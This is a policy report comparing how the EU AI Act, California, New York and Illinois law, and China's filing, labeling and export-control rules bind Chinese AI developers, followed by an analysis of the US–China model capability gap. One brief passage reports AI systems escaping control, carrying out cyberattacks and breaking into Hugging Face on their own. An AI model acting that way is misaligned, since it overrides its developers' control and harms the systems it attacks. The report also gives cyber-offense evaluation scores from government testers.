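The EU AI Act binds any Chinese developer that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union, even if it only posts the model's parameters for free download. The three American state laws do not exempt foreign companies either, but no Chinese developer appears to have trained a model large enough for them to cover. As of December 2026, neither the European Commission nor any of the three states has publicly brought a case against a Chinese developer under these laws. European authorities have restricted Chinese AI mostly under data protection law.

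### How the EU AI Act reaches a company in China

Article 2 of the Act, reproduced by ETO AGORA, covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, whether they are "established or located within the Union or in a third country". A developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model there as part of a commercial activity, even for free. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) give examples of how this can happen, such as through a programming interface, a chatbot website, a phone app or a public repository. A Beijing company that uploads its model to a repository run by someone else is still the provider.

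A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before releasing a model there. Under Article 54, reproduced in *Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*, the representative answers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The representative must resign if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, and must tell the AI Office why. A Chinese company therefore can't satisfy the rule for long with a representative in name only.

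The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate the total before the main training run starts. The notice must state the figure to two significant digits and explain the calculation. Kimi K3 is almost certainly above the threshold, and a notice for it would give the Commission its training compute, which outsiders have had to guess.

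Moonshot could argue that K3 is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It would have to show that K3 falls short of the most advanced models, which would be difficult given K3's test results. Filing the argument would not suspend Moonshot's duties. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative and fine the provider.

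Open release reduces a provider's obligations only for models below the threshold. The provider of a smaller model under a free and open-source license does not need a representative or most of the technical documentation, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, could qualify for this exemption. Systemic-risk models are excluded, so K3 could not qualify under any license.

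The Commission began enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported, and the Digital Omnibus did not change that date. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains that models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The later deadline applies to R1 but not to K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026.

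The maximum fine is 3 percent of annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a fine can take a larger share of revenue from a small Chinese developer than from a large American one. Moonshot had roughly $200 million in annual recurring revenue in May 2026. Three percent of that is $6 million, so its maximum fine would be €15 million. Alibaba, with annual revenue of more than $100 billion, could face a fine of over $3 billion.

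### What Chinese developers have done

No major Chinese developer has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. TechInformed noted their absence from the first list of signatories in August 2025. In September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) still included none of them. It named 21 companies, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter.

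A company can comply without signing. Meta has not signed either, but it has published a training-data summary for its model Muse Spark on the Commission's template. Maynard, who keeps a dataset of these summaries, had found them for eleven models from seven providers by mid-2026, none of them Chinese. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not used the template either.

The template may be particularly awkward for some Chinese companies, because it requires providers to name the commercially available models they used to generate synthetic training data. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distillation, and Moonshot might have to either confirm the accusation in its summary or break the law by submitting a false one.

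Chinese developers also did not sign a separate EU code on labeling AI-generated content. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese business site, reports that about 190 organizations had signed the code by August, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral. The only Chinese signatory it found was the computer maker Lenovo.

There is no public sign that a Chinese developer has notified the Commission of a systemic-risk model or appointed a representative under the AI Act, though either could have happened privately. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects these appointments. He has a commercial interest in the point because he founded a company that sells this kind of representation, but the Act clearly requires the appointments.

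The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, declined to name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She said the office had asked some developers of the most advanced models about security and more than 30 companies about copyright. The copyright requests went to developers that had not published the training-data form or had ignored informal questions.

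Several Chinese developers probably fit that description. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) adds that the recipients came from different regions, which is consistent with some being Chinese but doesn't establish it.

The Commission has so far directed its public pressure at American companies. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that in October it demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems that had escaped control. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the demand the first test of the Commission's new powers.

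That choice of targets does not prove a bias against American developers. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. A regulator would probably ask about that first. A better test of bias will be whether the Commission pursues a Chinese developer that has published nothing and does not answer letters.

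### What national regulators did about DeepSeek

Well before the Commission could enforce the AI Act, national authorities used other laws against DeepSeek. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company in January 2025 what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data.

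In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content. She objected that DeepSeek was sending German users' data to China without showing that the data would have protection equivalent to the EU's. She filed the report under the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to consider such notices but lets them decide whether to remove the content.

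DeepSeek has cooperated in other cases. Italy's competition authority, acting under consumer law, closed an investigation after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can produce false information. In South Korea, the company suspended new downloads in February 2025 at the privacy regulator's request, then restored them in April after revising its privacy policy. These cases suggest that a Chinese developer will change its conduct to stay in a market, at least when the changes are easy to make.

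None of these authorities examined whether DeepSeek's models were dangerous. The data protection cases were about an app that sends conversations to servers in China, and that objection doesn't apply when a European organization runs the same model on its own machines. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that EU agencies are evaluating Chinese models on their own secure infrastructure. But some regulators worry that companies are adopting Chinese AI without realizing it, through open-source software that depends on it, according to *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026).

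### The state laws

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers wherever they are based. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, so releasing weights counts. New York's RAISE Act also has no exemption for foreign companies, but it requires a link to the state, such as deploying or operating the model there. Illinois uses largely the same definitions.

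If a Chinese developer exceeded the 10^26 threshold, the extent of its obligations would depend on the revenue test. The table shows the likely result for five companies.

| Developer | Annual revenue above $500 million? | Duties after training a model above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Yes | Full duties, with civil penalties |
| Tencent | Yes | Full duties, with civil penalties |
| ByteDance | Yes | Full duties, with civil penalties |
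| Moonshot AI | Probably not yet | Model reports and incident reports, without civil penalties |
| DeepSeek | Unclear | Depends on its affiliates' revenue |

DeepSeek might count as a large frontier developer despite its small sales, because the revenue test includes affiliates. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls High-Flyer, a hedge fund with billions of dollars under management. A fund with $8 billion that earned 40 percent in a year and kept a fifth of the profit would collect $640 million in fees, enough for DeepSeek to qualify.

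A state would find it harder to collect a penalty from a Chinese developer than to show that the law applies to it. Alibaba and ByteDance have American subsidiaries that a state could sue. If a company has no offices or assets in the United States, an attorney general would first have to persuade a court that the company had enough contact with the state, and a Chinese court is unlikely to collect an American state's fine. So OpenAI's Chris Lehane was probably right when he told Newsom that some Chinese companies would not abide by state law. But the fine they escaped would be small, at most $1 million for a first violation.

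States can also act against a Chinese developer without using a training-compute threshold. In February 2025, ten months before she signed the RAISE Act, Governor Hochul banned DeepSeek from New York's government devices, citing surveillance and censorship.

### Who owes what for a downloaded model?

Suppose a French software company downloads Kimi K3, runs it on its own servers and sells a customer-service chatbot built on it. Moonshot made K3 available for download in the EU, so under the Commission's guidelines Moonshot is the model's provider and must meet the systemic-risk obligations. The French company is the chatbot's provider, so it must tell users that they are talking to a machine, but it does not have to evaluate K3 for systemic risks.

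The French company could take over the model duties by retraining K3 heavily. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. K3's main run used about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the cutoff is about 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If a company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

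At American prices, that much training would cost between $4 million and $41 million, depending on which threshold applied and how efficiently the company used its chips. Ordinary fine-tuning costs far less, so few European users of Chinese models would become providers by accident.

| What happens to K3 | Moonshot | The company using K3 |
|---|---|---|
| French company runs it unmodified in a chatbot | Systemic-risk duties | Duties for the chatbot only |
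| French company fine-tunes it lightly | Systemic-risk duties | Duties for the chatbot only |
| French company retrains it with more than a third of the original compute | Systemic-risk duties for the original | Systemic-risk duties for the modified model, including notification |
| American cloud company serves it unmodified in Europe | Systemic-risk duties | Duties for any AI system it builds on K3 |
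| American cloud company serves it unmodified in the United States | None under the three state laws | None under the three state laws |

If K3 were above 10^26, the state laws would cover Moonshot but still not the American cloud company, which did not train the model.

A Chinese developer can shift the European duties to its customers by supplying the model outside the EU first and clearly excluding distribution and use inside the EU. A company that then builds the model into a product and sells that product in Europe becomes the model's provider. Tencent's license for Hunyuan-Large, released in November 2024, excluded the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

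A license like that can keep the developer outside the AI Act, but the developer gives up the European market. A European company that ignored the exclusion would breach the license and inherit duties it could barely perform, since it would know little about how the developer had trained the model.

Even without such an exclusion, the French company has a problem if Moonshot ignores the Act. Providers must give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand what the models can and can't do. If Moonshot doesn't supply it, the French company can use a reporting channel the AI Office has opened for this purpose, but it may find it easier to switch to another model.

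### Does equal text mean an equal burden?

Opponents of compute-threshold rules can fairly argue that weak enforcement favors Chinese developers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell widely in Europe and have to answer the European Commission's questions, while a Chinese start-up can upload a model without publishing any safety documents, and regulators may not object.

The Commission may be slow to object. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. An overstretched AI Office might well concentrate on companies that respond to its inquiries.

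A counterargument is that developers who ignore the Act put their European sales at risk. If a provider doesn't answer a request, the Commission can issue a second one and then fine the company for not answering. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was talking about American developers, but the power covers Chinese ones too.

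Chinese developers have European sales worth protecting. Huxiu reports that Siemens has expanded its partnership with Alibaba Cloud and is building Qwen models into its industrial software. A company like Siemens is unlikely to keep a model in its products if the Commission has ordered the model's withdrawal.

The possible fine also makes evasion look unprofitable, at least in theory. If compliance costs about €1 million per model, as The Future Society's figures suggest, a one-in-fifteen chance of a €15 million fine would cancel the saving. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a company with no European assets might never pay. The threat to such a company's sales matters more than the fine.

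That threat is weaker for open-weight models. If the Commission ordered Anthropic to withdraw a Claude model from Europe, Anthropic could cut off access the same day, because customers reach Claude through servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners. If Moonshot obeyed the same order for K3, it could stop selling access and take down the download page, but copies that European companies had already downloaded would keep working. An American open-weight developer would have the same advantage, but the most capable open-weight models are now Chinese, so in practice a recall would hurt American developers more.

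Unless there is a recall, the uneven enforcement puts American developers at only a small disadvantage. A Chinese company that ignores the Act saves only the cost of compliance and perhaps a few days before release. Those savings could help it win some European customers but are far too small to close a capability gap of several months.

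## What does China require of its own developers?

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must test the chatbot's answers, largely on politics, and in practice must wait for government clearance before launch. Neither California nor the European Union requires such a wait. China requires much less of a company that only trains models, uses them internally or offers them abroad, so its rules delay domestic products more than research.

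### The path to a public launch

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, has been adding AI rules since 2022. These rules would apply, for example, to a start-up in Hangzhou that has trained its own model and wants to offer a chatbot to the public in China.

The start-up has to file its algorithm. According to an overview by the law firm Han Kun (2026), the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and the 2023 rules on "deep synthesis" (software that generates text, voices or images) require this of services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people. Regulators count almost any chatbot open to the public as such a service. The start-up must describe the algorithm, its purpose and its risks. The 2022 rules allow ten working days after launch to file, so algorithm filing alone need not delay the launch.

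The wait comes from the August 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (translated in AGORA), which require a security assessment as well as the algorithm filing. The text doesn't mention a license, but CAC has used it to create a separate filing procedure that it expects companies to complete before launch. The start-up gives its provincial internet office the assessment, a list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions and its user agreement. The office tests the chatbot and sends the file to CAC, which makes the final decision and publishes the names of the services that pass.

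A company that builds on someone else's filed model follows a shorter process, in which it registers with the local office and displays the model's name and number in its product.

The Interim Measures have no compute or revenue threshold. A ten-person company that opens a chatbot to the public using its own small model goes through the same filing as Alibaba. But the Measures apply only to services offered to the public inside China. They exclude research and internal use (Han Kun, 2023), and a company that serves only foreign customers doesn't have to file either.

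### What the chatbot has to pass

In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which turned the security assessment into a list of numerical tests. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The table gives the 2024 document's main figures.

| What the company checks | Minimum size | Required result |
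|---|---|---|
| Training data, reviewed by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, reviewed by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| List of blocked keywords | 10,000 keywords | None |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000, drawn from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300, drawn from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
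| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300, drawn from a bank of 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

A company must also sample each source of training data before using it, and reject the source if more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or harmful.

A company can't pass both refusal tests with a chatbot that declines every question touching on politics. Such a chatbot would pass the first but fail the second, because the questions it should answer include ones about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The developer therefore has to teach the model to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way.

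The test questions cover 31 risks. Eight concern "core socialist values", including inciting people to overthrow the state or break up the country, and nine are forms of discrimination. The rest concern commercial wrongdoing, personal rights such as privacy, and accuracy in sensitive uses such as medical advice. None specifically concerns a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or that escapes its developer's control. TC260's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework discusses such dangers, but a chatbot doesn't have to pass a test for them before launch.

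### How many services, and how long they wait

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 applications built on filed models, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November 2026. The table shows the pace of filings and registrations. Its earlier figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Digital Policy Alert's reports for January–February and March–April, and reports by the business news outlet Yicai for May–June and July–August.

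| Period | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 |
| Total | 1,245 | 955 |

CAC completed about 37 filings a month in 2025 and about 67 a month in September and October 2026, so the system can evidently handle more applicants than it used to. The counts exclude companies that are still waiting or gave up.

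The best figure on waiting times comes from Beijing, which has filed more models than any other city. In February 2026, officials there said that filing now took two months on average and that local companies had completed 216 filings, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The officials had introduced one-to-one guidance for applicants. The city was advertising its own performance, and its average may exclude the time companies spend preparing their tests. Companies in provinces with less experienced officials could well wait longer.

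### Labels, fines and newer rules

Since September 2025, companies in China have had to give AI-generated content one label that people can see or hear, such as a line of text on a video, and another in the file's metadata that identifies the company that produced the content. Social media platforms have to check for the metadata label and warn users when they find one. By February 2026, regulators were cracking down on false posts without AI labels, according to a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree.

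Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 brought AI into the law for the first time, with a general commitment to support research and strengthen safety oversight. The larger change for companies was to the fines, which can now reach 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for failing to stop the spread of prohibited content, if the consequences are especially serious. Fines under the separate law on personal information can reach 50 million yuan or 5 percent of annual revenue.

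In April 2026, CAC and four other departments issued rules, effective in July, for chatbots that imitate human personalities. Providers must manage safety from a service's launch to its shutdown and may not give users' conversations to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). CAC listed one such chatbot service among the filings it completed in September and October.

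The Supreme People's Court has also issued an opinion on liability for AI. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that a provider of generative AI software is liable only if it was at fault, but that the court, in its official commentary, expects developers to take more care as their systems become more autonomous. China still has no general AI law, though its main planning agency said in July that it was speeding up work on one.

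Enforcement is extensive but patchy. Merits & Tree's July 2026 newsletter reports that CAC dealt with more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a campaign against abuses. That is about nine times the number of services and applications that had completed filing or registration by the end of June. Some of the 14,000 may have been tiny tools or may have broken other rules, but many small products appear to reach the public without filing or registration.

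### Export controls with a compute threshold

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would restrict the core technology of any large model that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world, according to Rong Zhihui (2026) in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang. California's law uses the same compute figure. Companies would need a license to export restricted technology, and the draft would ban the export of any model trained on what China classes as core national data.

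Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it meets the Chinese test even though its training compute is probably far below SB 53's threshold. Rong also lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as having more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion but qualifies through its ranking.

The draft changes little in practice for open-weight models. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt, according to the notice from China's commerce ministry (2026). Future open-source releases would get automatic licenses, which the ministry told Xinhua it would issue almost as soon as a company applied. Baidu could not use the exemption for ERNIE 5.0 because the model is closed.

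Foreign customers could keep using restricted models through an app, a website or a programming interface, because the technology stays in China. A company would need a license to install such a model on a customer's servers abroad. If the company put it on its own cloud servers abroad, the license could be automatic.

Public comment closed on 15 November, but one part of the scheme already applies. Until the final list takes effect, a company must register before it sells a listed technology to a foreign buyer, licenses it for use abroad or passes under foreign control. It must report the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. According to Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, DeepSeek and MiniMax both registered and went ahead with open releases and overseas licensing within a week of the announcement. The account was trying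 to reassure foreign readers, but two quick approvals are consistent with what the ministry promised.

The start-up Manus fared much worse under China's rules on foreign investment. It built a popular AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in the summer of 2025. Rong reports that Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would remain independent. No compute-triggered rule in America or Europe gives a government the power to block a developer's sale. Investors in other Chinese start-ups now have to consider that they may be unable to sell to an American company.

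Automatic licenses also give Beijing a new way to restrict open releases, because officials who approve every one today could later stop approving them without writing a new law.

### How the rules compare

| | China's Interim Measures | California SB 53 | EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Offering generative AI to the public in China, where it could influence opinion | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission |
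| Timing | Tests and filing before public launch, in practice | Model report by the day of release | Notice within two weeks of crossing the threshold; other duties continue after release |
| Subject | Mainly prohibited political content, plus discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongs | Catastrophic harm | Systemic risks, including large-scale harm |
| Publicity | CAC publishes the service's name; test results stay private | Safety framework and model reports are public, with redactions | Most safety documents go only to the Commission |
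| Can the government block a launch? | Yes, by withholding the filing | No | No, but it can order a recall |
| Penalty | Suspension of the service; fines of up to 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The maximum fines in China and California are similar, and both are trivial for a leading developer. Suspension of service is a bigger threat in China, because a company whose chatbot goes offline loses users to competitors.

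China's rules and SB 53 cover different subjects, and that difference is more important for safety than for competition. A Chinese chatbot can pass every political test and still give useful help to someone planning a cyberattack, while SB 53 doesn't regulate what an American model says about politics. The paperwork each government requires therefore wouldn't give the other the information it wants.

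### Does China leave its developers free?

China has cleared more than 1,200 services one at a time, so Eric Schmidt was wrong about chatbots when he said that China was not busy stopping things with regulation. The American compute threshold probably covers five companies, and all of them can launch without approval.

China's Interim Measures don't require a filing for models used only in internal research. If Moonshot trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and used it only to help its own engineers, it would have nothing to file, because it would not be serving the public. In California, a large developer would have to cover such a model in its safety framework and quarterly risk summaries.

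The best argument that China's rules are lighter concerns laboratories' use of AI to speed up their own research, which China exempts and California regulates. This difference matters most if the race depends mainly on which country's laboratories do this. But the quarterly summary California requires takes little time, and SB 53 doesn't let the state stop or delay the research.

Open release also falls partly outside the Chinese system. The Interim Measures regulate services, so a company can generally publish a model's parameters before it has filed a chatbot based on them. Developers abroad can use the model immediately, but a Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on it still has to meet the regulator's requirements.

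### Has filing slowed Chinese developers?

The clearest delay came at the beginning. Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users in March 2023 but did not open it to the public until 31 August, about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. That five-and-a-half-month wait was long in a year when American companies were signing up millions of users. It was partly due to the government still writing its rules, so it is a poor guide to how long filing takes now.

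The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and others. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that the company's model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked its peers for advice, made some guesses and passed on the second attempt. The process took months. This is one anonymous account and may not be typical, but it shows how a vague standard can take longer to meet than a strict one.

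Filing also takes staff time, though the published minimums are manageable. Reviewing 4,000 training items and 1,600 answers at two minutes each would take about 187 hours, and writing 3,000 test questions at ten minutes each would take another 500. Together that is about four months' work for one person, not including compiling the keyword list or retraining a model that fails. A ten-person start-up would notice this workload far more than Alibaba would.

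Apple had one of the longest waits. It launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the United States in October 2024, but Yicai did not report until November 2026 that the service had completed its Chinese filing for tablets and laptops. Apple also needed Chinese partners and was caught up in a trade dispute, so filing may explain only part of the delay. Still, China's system can protect its developers from American competition in the Chinese market.

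Other evidence suggests that filing does not delay each new model. CAC recorded only one change to an existing filing in September and October 2026, although Chinese companies update their models often. Either most updates don't require a formal change or companies file some new versions as separate services. If the first explanation is right, a company waits once for its chatbot's filing and can then improve the underlying model with little further delay.

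Beijing's average wait of two months is about 25 times as long as the delay that a 1 percent compliance cost would cause an American developer. If the wait held up research as well, it would hurt developers as much as a 28 percent rise in the price of computing power, assuming that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. But Moonshot's engineers can start on the next model while officials test the current one. The delay mostly reduces Chinese developers' users and revenue at home, where their domestic rivals face the same wait.

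Chinese developers made fast progress under these rules, and Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on several tests. The rules may still have done harm, since Chinese models might have been even better without them, and CAC's statistics would not include a start-up that ran out of money while waiting to launch. But the progress suggests that a country can require months of testing before a public launch and have developers near the frontier, provided it leaves their research alone. American opponents of SB 53 would therefore do better to look for harm in its duties on internal use than in the reports it requires on new models.

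## What sets the gap between American and Chinese models?

On most broad measures, the best Chinese models match American models released four to seven months earlier. The main cause is that leading American developers have roughly ten times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals. Chinese developers make up for part of the shortage by copying American methods and training on the outputs of American models. Chip export policy can change the gap by many months, while complying with compute-triggered rules probably delays an American developer by days.

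### How wide is the gap?

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months over that period, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

Kimi K3 seemed to narrow the American lead in July 2026, but how much depends on the index. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind American models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index.

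The two indexes disagree because they weight tests differently. Artificial Analysis chooses its weights by hand, and 58 percent went to short coding problems and tasks in which a model works through many steps with software tools. K3 is strong at these. Epoch instead estimates from the scores themselves how hard each test is and how sharply it separates similar models:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

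A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Because one calculation covers all models and tests, a model gains little from doing well on tests that many other models pass. K3 also did poorly on hard mathematics, where it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which is about seven months older.

Cyberattack tests showed a larger difference. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked K3 to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 scored 32 percent (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026). K3 never gained full control of the target, but the leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

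The two institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes ran the American models without their usual safeguards, so an ordinary customer may not be able to get the same results from them.

When progress is fast, a model can score much lower than the leading ones and still be only a short time behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compared the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with earlier American ones and found a gap of four months on short tasks and nearly seven months on simulated networks.

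Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, in October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model matched an American model from June on three new simulated networks, a gap of about four months.

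| Measure | Chinese model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, average since 2023 | Best available at the time | 7 |
| Epoch's index, as estimated by scaling01 | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 4.4–5.3 |
| Artificial Analysis index, as estimated by scaling01 | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 1.2–1.6 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4 |
| AISI, original simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Almost 7 |
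| AISI, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | About 4 |

Point scores for K3.1 Pro vary more than estimates of the gap in months. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the model 55 points and fourth place. According to 佘's *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), Artificial Analysis expected at launch that the model's open release would cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3. By December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put its score at 46 to 47, 11 to 12 points behind the leaders. A finished model does not get worse in six weeks, so Artificial Analysis has probably changed the tests in its index.

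All these estimates count from release dates, which can understate the American lead. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing by American companies could add another month to the true gap, and also suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models because the law on releasing them was uncertain.

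If that guess is right, caution delays American releases by weeks, far longer than compliance costs alone would suggest. Opponents of regulation could reasonably cite that delay. But the post doesn't name a law that caused it, and American companies already tested their models before any compute-triggered rules took effect.

### Computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers were using at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and xAI 0.6 million. OpenAI's total had roughly quadrupled in each of the previous two years.

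Chinese developers publish less, but a transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's private question-and-answer session with investors leaked online in July 2026. According to Cunningham, Liang reportedly said DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series.

An Nvidia B200 has about 2.3 times the top speed of an H100, so Liang's figure is equivalent to roughly 9,000 H100s. OpenAI was using about 190 times as much computing power at the end of 2025. That ratio greatly exaggerates the gap between the two companies because it leaves out DeepSeek's Nvidia chips, which it still appears to reserve for its most important training runs.

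Liang's exchange rate of four Huawei chips to one Nvidia chip also depends on the task. Cunningham compared Huawei's newer chips with Nvidia's GB300 and found the rate reasonable for answering users' questions, which takes three to five Huawei chips for each GB300. Training a frontier model takes eight to ten, because it requires more raw calculation and constant communication between chips. At that ratio, DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips would do the training work of 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s.

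China cannot easily make up the difference by producing more chips. According to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China. More than half the chips from SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, were reportedly defective, compared with about a tenth at Taiwan's TSMC. Developers also complained that Huawei's software crashed often and was poorly documented.

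Chinese supply has grown since then. Cunningham estimates that Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, shipped 142,000 AI chips in 2025. But a developer can't simply combine chips from several makers into one training cluster, because the chips use different software and number formats.

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a tenfold shortage would put Chinese models about 18 months behind. Epoch's average capability gap is only seven months, which corresponds to a 2.4-fold shortage. Chinese developers would therefore have made up a factor of about four in other ways. This calculation is rough because it leaves out progress in algorithms.

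### Capital and talent

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. At that rate, it would spend $3.5 billion about every 26 days. Moonshot raised the same amount in a funding round that valued the company at $35 billion.

China's larger AI companies, unlike its start-ups, have plenty of money. ByteDance recently signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT. But export controls limit the computing power these companies can buy, so more investment would close less of the gap than the dollar figures suggest.

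American companies also pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, while their counterparts at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. The great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and Epoch thinks pay is part of the reason.

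Nobody appears to have estimated how many months of the gap come from talent, and talent's effect is hard to separate from that of compute. Researchers with more chips can test more ideas, so the companies with the most computing power also attract researchers. OpenAI and Google produced many of the field's most important advances, including modern language models and reasoning models. DeepSeek has also contributed widely used methods, so a shortage of chips doesn't prevent original work.

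Chips and money don't guarantee a place at the frontier either. Amazon has far more of both than Moonshot, but its model Ergo took 177 days to match Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index benchmark, according to EconoTimes. Differences between American and Chinese law can't explain that lag, which is about as long as the gap between the two countries' best models.

### Can a developer catch up with less compute?

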